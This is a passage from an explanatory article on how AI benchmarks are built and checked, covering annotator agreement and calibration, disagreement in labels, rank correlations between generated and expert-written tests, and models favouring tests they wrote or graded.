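| Whether a model's work matched a professional's | Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% |

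Readers can't rank these figures because they use different measures. For example, the third and fourth rows describe the same labels, although 71.4% looks much better than 0.428.

### What agreement means for a model's score

Researchers often treat agreement among people as the best score a model could get. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for models trained on these preferences. Their system chose the preferred report 65.7% of the time, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs.

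This is wrong because the system had to match the majority of three annotators, while 71.4% is how often one annotator matched another. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. A system that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score about 79%. The system scored 65.7%, so it probably got many of the unanimous pairs wrong.

### How physicians graded HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, scores responses against separate criteria, but checking many of them still requires clinical judgement. Its rubrics were written by 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, and cover 5,000 conversations about health (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Each rubric lists what a good response should include or avoid, such as advice or a follow-up question. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a dangerous suggestion can cancel out several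 good ones. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, and an LLM judge checks responses against them.

Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34 cover behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as sending someone with an emergency to hospital. For these, the builders required several physicians to agree that the criterion suited the conversation. A user who wants scores based on medical consensus can use these 34 alone, but will lose most of the detail that physicians thought important in particular cases.

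The researchers compared the LLM judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians who also graded responses on the 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. Physicians therefore didn't predict one another's verdicts much better than the model did. DRBench Pro's best judge reached 0.893 on the same measure, though a third annotator had already settled the labels it was compared with. It is also harder to decide whether a response recommends emergency care clearly enough than whether a report mentions saved games.

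### Pilots and guidelines

Low agreement often means that the instructions are unclear, so benchmark builders usually test them before the main work starts. Several annotators independently label the same small set of items, discuss their disagreements, and revise the instructions. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, states that this pilot is meant to find labels that people can't apply consistently, not to produce usable data.

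Revising the guidelines can raise agreement between annotators, but it doesn't always. In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023), three annotators marked financial concepts in a report of 1,291 sentences. The weighted kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.27, 0.35 and 0.35. In a second round, after the researchers had changed the guidelines, two pairs improved to 0.45 and 0.60, while the third stayed at 0.35.

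From then on, only one annotator worked on each report. This is common because it saves money, but the labels then depend partly on which annotator got which report. Some expert benchmarks, such as the repaired CMT-Benchmark, have the same weakness.

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), a study of how to label text with language models, found that existing guidelines often fail because people interpret them differently, and that high agreement usually takes several rounds of revision. After revision, the mean kappa was still only 0.529 on a final sample of 109 proposals and 0.567 on a final sample of 180 reviews.

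Benchmark builders can also write criteria that leave less room for interpretation. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how legal and tax specialists at Thomson Reuters wrote rubrics for long research reports. The specialists, most with over ten years' experience, first researched each question themselves. They then had to word every criterion so that a professional in the same field, but with no experience of that niche, could score a report correctly. This widens the pool of possible graders and should make their scores more consistent. It may also discourage criteria that only a specialist in the niche could apply.

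### Calibration and adjudication

Calibration trains annotators to apply a guideline in the same way. Lv and colleagues gave each annotator 20 practice pairs and accepted only annotators who matched the researchers' choices at least 80% of the time. During the main work, 5% of the pairs in each batch had known labels, and anyone who fell below 80% on these had to stop and retrain. The researchers also reviewed batches in which Fleiss' kappa was below 0.4.

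The annotators later agreed with each other on only 71.4% of pairs, so the practice pairs were probably easier than the rest. The test removes careless readers, but it also removes careful readers whose taste differs from the researchers'. Lv and colleagues say they didn't want to enforce one aesthetic preference, but annotators who want to keep the job have a good reason to learn the researchers' taste.

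When annotators still disagree, someone else can choose the final label, which is called adjudication. In DRBench Pro, a third annotator did this after rereading the relevant passages. Adjudication gives each item a single answer, but it doesn't mean the original annotators agreed. A useful agreement figure is therefore calculated from the labels before adjudication, as Huang and colleagues' is.

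*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, combines all these steps. Financial experts revised the guideline, two annotators repeated the pilot until their agreement was stable, and the experts settled later disagreements. Before adjudication, the weighted kappa was 0.75 for how logical an episode was and 0.71 for how realistic it was. Two people who had not helped develop the guideline then annotated a tenth of the data and agreed at 0.90 and 0.78, which suggests that people can apply the written guideline consistently without having taken part in the discussions that produced it.

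The benchmark's LLM judge had an easier test, because the builders measured its agreement on the same 300 adjudicated episodes they had used to adjust its prompt. Agreement was 0.89 for logic and 0.70 for realism, but these figures may be too high, since a prompt can end up fitting the quirks of the examples used to improve it. *NewsBench* (2026) sets aside some expert-labelled examples to test its judges, but uses the results to revise the instructions and test again, so the examples gradually become less useful as an independent check. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, leaves its human annotators' practice cases out of the published agreement figures.

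### Whether disagreement is a mistake

All this work assumes that disagreement is a problem. Many benchmark builders see it that way because a model's answer has to be marked right or wrong, and the score is hard to interpret if the answer key changes with the annotator. They are often correct, as with the impossible negative ratio in the physics audit, which was an arithmetic error rather than a legitimate point of view.

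Other researchers argue that datasets should record disagreement on contested questions. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes genuine variation in people's judgements from annotation errors. A majority vote gives a 3–2 split the same label as a 5–0 one, so later users of the data can't tell them apart. Plank therefore wants researchers to publish each annotator's label instead of only the final one.

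In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers must choose between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, though either can be right. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in a guideline. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the spread of answers is itself a result.

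Three separate groups of annotators labeled the same 200 social media posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group that followed a detailed guideline. The third group, which received only a short definition of hate speech, agreed as little as the first. Short instructions like these are common, and they leave it unclear whether annotators disagree about the post or about what the researchers want.

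With the guideline, annotators judged whether a post broke a particular set of rules, but their views of what is hateful didn't change. Similarly, after enough rounds of revision, a benchmark question such as "Is this good legal advice?" can become "Does this advice contain the eight points on our list?" Annotators then agree more about whether the advice contains those points, but not necessarily about whether it is good.

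The prescriptive approach makes more sense for most benchmark questions with a factual answer. It works less well when competent professionals would give different advice. In Patel's benchmark, for example, a hospital officer has to decide whether to promote a brilliant but difficult doctor. For questions like this, a benchmark builder could accept any recommendation that a reasonable share of experts support and grade the argument for it.

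It is often hard to predict which kind of disagreement a question will produce, but showing the annotators each other's reasons can reveal it. If one of them has overlooked a sentence or miscalculated, they will usually settle the disagreement quickly. If they understand each other's arguments and still disagree, more training is unlikely to help.

RuleSafe-VL lets annotators mark a case as underdetermined when the available evidence doesn't settle it. They refer a case to an adjudicator when a decision would require guessing a user's identity or intentions. RuleSafe-VL states that calibration isn't meant to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases. Annotators can then agree that a case has no clear answer, and a benchmark can test whether a model recognises this too.

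### What is lost by keeping only unanimous questions

A simpler solution is to drop every question on which experts disagree. Similarly, GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly. For questions with a factual answer, this is a sensible way to remove those with bad answer keys, though it also removes sound questions that were too hard for one of the reviewers.

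Keeping only unanimous items discards more data when annotators judge quality. Lv and colleagues would have lost 42% of their pairs, or nearly 2,400 comparisons. Their kappas imply that annotators were unanimous on about 63% of the law pairs but only 51% of the arts pairs, so the remaining set would contain a larger share of law and a smaller share of arts. It would also contain fewer close comparisons, which developers need when choosing between two good systems.

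Three people can all agree on a question that experts in general dispute. Suppose each pair of reports was either obvious to everyone or a toss-up on which experts were evenly split. Three people would all agree on a quarter of the toss-ups by chance. For 57.8% of all pairs to be unanimous, 44% would have to be obvious and another 14% would be toss-ups on which the three happened to agree. Experts in general would then be evenly split on about a quarter of the unanimous pairs.

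### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions and be wrong together on 1%. But if both make the same errors because they learned from the same outdated textbook, they will agree on every question and be wrong on 10%.

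Annotators are more likely to make the same mistakes if they are trained on one guideline, because an error in the guideline becomes an error in everyone's labels. Giving them the same AI assistant also makes shared mistakes more likely. In the workshop study with 94.6% agreement, both annotators had help from a language model, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions, which neither kappa nor AC1 corrects for. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the LLM judges' verdicts and the other annotator's labels until the first two labels were in.

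Practice items with known labels don't solve the problem of errors that all the annotators share, since somebody had to choose those labels. To find such an error, a benchmark builder needs evidence from outside the annotation, such as the published papers that FutureHouse compared with the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. For a preference between two well-written reports, there may be no such evidence, in which case the most a builder can do is publish how many experts chose each report and why.

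## Whether the choice of author changes how models rank

A benchmark with easy questions and some wrong answer keys can still rank models correctly, and for many users that is enough. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know which is better, and cares little whether they score 60% and 70% or 80% and 90%. Supporters of generated benchmarks have reported that these rank models almost exactly as existing benchmarks do. Shashidhar and colleagues found a rank correlation of 1.00 between a generated version of MMLU and the original. Yuan and colleagues found an average of 0.966 between BenchMaker's tests and three established benchmarks.

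### What a rank correlation measures

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose an expert-written test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a generated test ranks them A, B, D, C, E. Of the ten pairs of models, nine are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Spearman's rho, which uses the squared differences in rank, is 0.9 for the same rankings, so tau and rho values aren't directly comparable.

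When only a few models are compared, their rankings on expert-written and generated questions can correlate highly by chance. A random ordering of five models has about a 4% chance of reaching a Kendall's tau of 0.8. With four models, one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.67, and a random ordering does at least that well one time in six. Tau also doesn't show which pair was reversed, so a hospital choosing between two models can't tell from a tau of 0.8 whether both sets of questions rank those two in the same order.

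### Why spacing matters

Shashidhar and colleagues compared eight models on seven MMLU subjects and on new questions generated from Wikipedia pages about the same subjects. The averages below are calculated from the published subject scores, because several of the paper's own averages don't match those scores.

| Model | MMLU | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
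| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but most of that order was easy to get right because the models in 22 of the 28 pairs were more than five points apart on MMLU. A test that ordered those 22 pairs correctly and the other six at random would average a tau of 0.79.

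The models ranked second, third and fourth were within 0.6 points of each other on the generated questions, and the standard error of each average is about 0.9 points. The perfect rank correlation is therefore partly due to luck. If chance had reversed the order of those three models, Spearman's rho would have been 0.90.

Shashidhar and colleagues also report a much lower correlation, 0.30, across all 56 combinations of model and subject. This figure overstates how much the model rankings differ, because the generated social science questions were far harder than MMLU's (the best model scored 52% on them and 91% on the originals), while the virology questions were easier. Such shifts lower the correlation even if the models keep the same order within each subject.

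BenchMaker's result has a similar weakness. Its 12 models ranged from small ones such as Phi-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus, so many pairs were probably easy to rank. But Yuan and colleagues showed that the quality of the questions affects the result. On mathematics, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.69 when they simply asked a model for questions and 0.94 with the full procedure. Adding checks on the answers and making the questions harder each raised the correlation.

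### How many questions a close comparison needs

Yuan and colleagues give a formula for how confident one can be that the leading model is really better. If two models score *a* and *b* on *N* questions, then

z = (a − b)√N / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

The confidence is Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. (The paper prints 1 − Φ(z), which would make a larger lead less convincing.)

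If one model scores 70% on 500 questions and another scores 50%, the first almost certainly ranks higher. If the scores are 70% and 68%, confidence in the order is only about 75%, and reaching 95% would take about 2,900 questions. These estimates treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question usually takes fewer questions, but it still takes many more when the scores are close than when they are far apart.

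This is an argument for generated questions, because nobody can afford 2,900 questions from professors for every purpose. However, the formula accounts only for random error, so if the questions favour one model, adding more of the same kind makes people more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Models that rank themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, looked for this kind of favouritism. They define self-bias as follows:

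self-bias = the model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test than on the others.

Xu and colleagues studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text graded every translation of it from 1 to 6. The researchers ranked the models on each text by grade and averaged the ranks over the four languages.

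| Model translating | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test, so a buyer who used only one of these tests would rank its author first. Claude came last on the other two tests, so its self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55. GPT's test and Claude's test rank the models in exactly opposite orders, which gives a tau of −1.

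The bias appeared in every combination of model and language except Gemini on Kurdish (11 of 12), and statistical tests suggest that it wasn't due to chance.

The size of each model's bias is less certain, because the other models' tests aren't neutral. If Gemini's and Claude's tests each favour the model that wrote them, GPT will rank lower on both and seem to have a self-bias even if its own test is fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the true ranking. With only three models, each model's bias is judged against tests from just two others, both of which may be biased.

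### Writing the test and grading it

A model could gain an advantage from the texts it writes or from the grades it gives, so Xu and colleagues also tested the two separately. They isolated the effect of the writing by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic quality measure unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of the grading by using texts written by people.

| Self-bias when the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
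|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound each other. All three models had a larger bias when they did both than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT had an even larger bias when they only graded. The human-written texts were different texts, so the results aren't strictly comparable, and the evidence for compounding is clear only for Claude.

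Grading seems to be the larger problem, and it can affect expert-written benchmarks too, because a model may still favour its own answers when it marks them. The risk is probably greatest when the judge gives an overall mark for quality, as in this study. It is much lower when the judge only compares a short answer with a key, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

By the same reasoning, a generated multiple-choice test avoids the grading bias because a program can mark it, but it may still carry the smaller bias from having a model write the questions.

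### Repetitive texts

Part of the writing bias could come from models avoiding texts they can't translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with each text. When Xu and colleagues asked for the texts alone, the translations became worse, especially for Gemini's texts. This suggests that the models had been choosing sentences they could translate. But the self-bias remained, and in Bemba it was about as large as before.

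The researchers think the main cause is that each model has a narrow, recognisable way of writing in languages it handles poorly. Although they gave the models random topics, styles and lengths to encourage variety, a model's texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts. 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's kept repeating the same phrases. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word more than 50 times. Gemini's translation of this text replaced the repetition with "various other activities".

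Gemini was slightly better than the others at cleaning up its own repetitive texts, but it still left the repetition in more than 80% of them. Repetition also can't fully explain the bias, because GPT had a larger writing bias than Gemini with far fewer repetitive texts, and Claude had no repetitive texts but still showed the largest bias when it both wrote and graded.

Xu and colleagues compared self-bias on the 50 most similar and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba, and found it somewhat lower on the varied texts.

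| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most similar texts | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Writing and grading, most similar texts | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Choosing varied texts removed the bias that came from Claude writing them, but most of Claude's total bias remained because it still graded the translations. A test builder using this remedy has to generate about four times as many texts as the test needs, which takes little compute. The builder should also find another grader.

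Another remedy is to use several authors, as YourBench does. Averaging the three tests in the translation study puts Gemini first, GPT second and Claude third, the same order as in the peer rankings. Each model then has one favourable test and two unfavourable ones. But averaging is unfair to a model from a company with no author on the panel, since none of the tests favours it.

### How far the result extends beyond rare languages

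The researchers chose these languages partly because the models translated common ones almost perfectly. On texts translated from Chinese, each model still gave itself the highest average grade, but the differences were tiny, since there is little room for bias to show when nearly every translation gets close to full marks.

The results for texts written in English are more informative. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction, and some models ranked themselves lower than the other models ranked them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the varied English that all three models write, which leaves no such distinctive patterns.

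They also had the models write, answer and grade open-ended chatbot prompts. They describe the self-bias as near zero in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's was −0.21 in both languages, about the same as in Bemba (−0.22). So a benchmark builder can't assume that writing a test in English removes self-bias, especially if the model that wrote the test also grades it.

The bias mattered much less for weaker models. The three author models' Bemba tests all ranked the open-weight models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order, though the same authors' tests had given completely conflicting rankings of the authors themselves. A strong model can therefore reasonably write a test for much weaker ones, and Majurski and Matuszek also recommend this use for their generator.

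### Retrieval settings and language models

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) asked whether generated questions are a good guide for choosing either how a chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents or which language model writes its answers. They used four document collections. Two came from public benchmarks, and two held a software company's documentation and came with real questions from users. For each collection, they compared about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o.

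The first comparison covered four retrieval settings with the same language model. Three returned up to one, five or ten passages, and the fourth always returned ten, however poor the match. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, the settings ranked similarly on generated and human-written questions, with an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.84. On two other measures of similarity to the reference answer, the average was 0.67.

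The settings were fairly easy to rank, because fetching more passages usually helped. On context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come near the top of the results, the average tau was only 0.08. One passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, but most sets of human questions needed more. A builder who looked only at context precision on the generated questions might therefore fetch too few passages.

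This result fits with the Warsaw study by Kucia and Gawlik, in which generated questions made one retriever look better than it was for students. Kucia and Gawlik compared search methods, while these settings mostly differed in how many passages the system fetched. Generated questions seem to be a better guide to choosing the number of passages than to choosing a search method.

van Elburg and colleagues then kept the retrieval fixed and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. (One collection had only four, because the Llama model was no longer available.) The generated and human questions often produced quite different orders, and on some measures tau was negative.

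The researchers suggest two reasons, but tested neither. The generated questions were simpler and more specific, and GPT-4o may have written them in a style that suited itself. The human benchmarks weren't entirely neutral either. For the company's two collections, experts edited answers that a chatbot had written, so word-overlap scores may favour models that write like that chatbot.

The researchers compared four or five systems and didn't test whether any single correlation was statistically significant. The difference between the two experiments is still plausible. All the systems in the first experiment used the same language model and wrote in much the same style, so a question that favoured that style favoured them all equally. When the language models differ, such a question can favour some systems over others.

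### Changes of order on CondaQA

Gill and colleagues compared the order of five models on human-written and generated questions for two tests. The order was the same on DROP, a reading test about numbers, but changed considerably on CondaQA, a test about negation.

| Model | Human-written CondaQA | Generated CondaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0% (1st) | 81.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% (2nd) | 79.7% (4th) |
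| o3-mini | 72.4% (3rd) | 83.1% (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.7% (4th) | 76.3% (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% (5th) | 84.1% (1st) |

Six of the ten pairs of models are reversed, so Kendall's tau is −0.2. A stricter measure counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage. On that measure, Llama 3.3 fell from first to last.

Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. That is reasonable as a warning, but the models' scores were close and the test was short. By Yuan and colleagues' formula, even the gap between the first and last models on the 59 generated questions gives only about 86% confidence that those two are in the right order. The scores on DROP were further apart, which probably helped preserve the order.

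GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated questions but dropped from second to fourth on them, so simple self-bias doesn't explain the change in rankings. The two models that rose, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also from OpenAI and may have benefited from being similar to GPT-4 Turbo, but the sample is too small to tell.

### Testing for a family advantage

Zheng and colleagues looked for such resemblances in BenchBench, where models from several companies answered each other's questions. They compared each model family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on other families' questions. On computer science questions in English, most families did slightly better on their own, including GPT (by 2.6 percentage points) and Gemini (by 1.8), but Qwen did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse.

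Zheng and colleagues point out that a negative figure may only mean that a family writes hard questions. Their other results support this for Qwen, whose questions were the hardest for the whole panel, about four points harder than the rest. Adjusting for this turns Qwen's disadvantage into an advantage of about one point. Claude's questions were about three points harder, and the same adjustment leaves it with a disadvantage of about six points. These adjustments are rough because the difficulty figures leave out questions that needed a judge, but they suggest that most families gained little from answering their own questions.

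Zheng and colleagues also compared the model ranking from each generated test with a reference ranking. Agreement varied sharply between subjects and languages. Some of the reference rankings may come from the generated tests themselves, so high agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that a test matches a human-written one.

These family advantages are much smaller than the self-bias in the translation study, though the two are measured on different scales. The questions were in English or Chinese, programs marked most of the answers, and one outside judge marked the rest. With those precautions, the choice of author is unlikely to explain a lead of ten points but could explain a lead of two.

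### When experts filter questions against a model

Adversarial filtering can give expert-written tests the opposite bias, as Bowman and Dahl warned. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 800 of 1,000 questions, and the builder keeps only the 200 that A fails. A scores zero on these, or slightly more if it happens to get some right on a second attempt. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B solves 160 of them and scores 80%. If B fails 150 of the same questions, it scores 25%. B looks better than A in both cases, but its lead is smaller when more of their mistakes overlap.

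Filtering questions against several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but their scores all still fall relative to those of models not used in the filtering. A later model from the same company as one of the filtering models may also be at some disadvantage if it makes similar mistakes.

DROP offers some indirect evidence. Only its human-written questions had to be ones that an early reading model got wrong, yet the five later models ranked in the same order on the human-written and generated questions. Filtering against a much weaker model may therefore have little effect on how stronger models rank, though this is only one comparison, and the early model wasn't among those ranked.

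Humanity's Last Exam used GPT-4o, but not Grok 2, to filter its questions. Both models scored so close to zero that a difference between them could hardly appear.

A benchmark builder can check for this bias by keeping a random sample of the questions from before filtering. If specialists correct the answer keys for both the sample and the final test, and a model used for filtering ranks much lower on the final test than on the sample, the filtering has probably changed the models' ranking.
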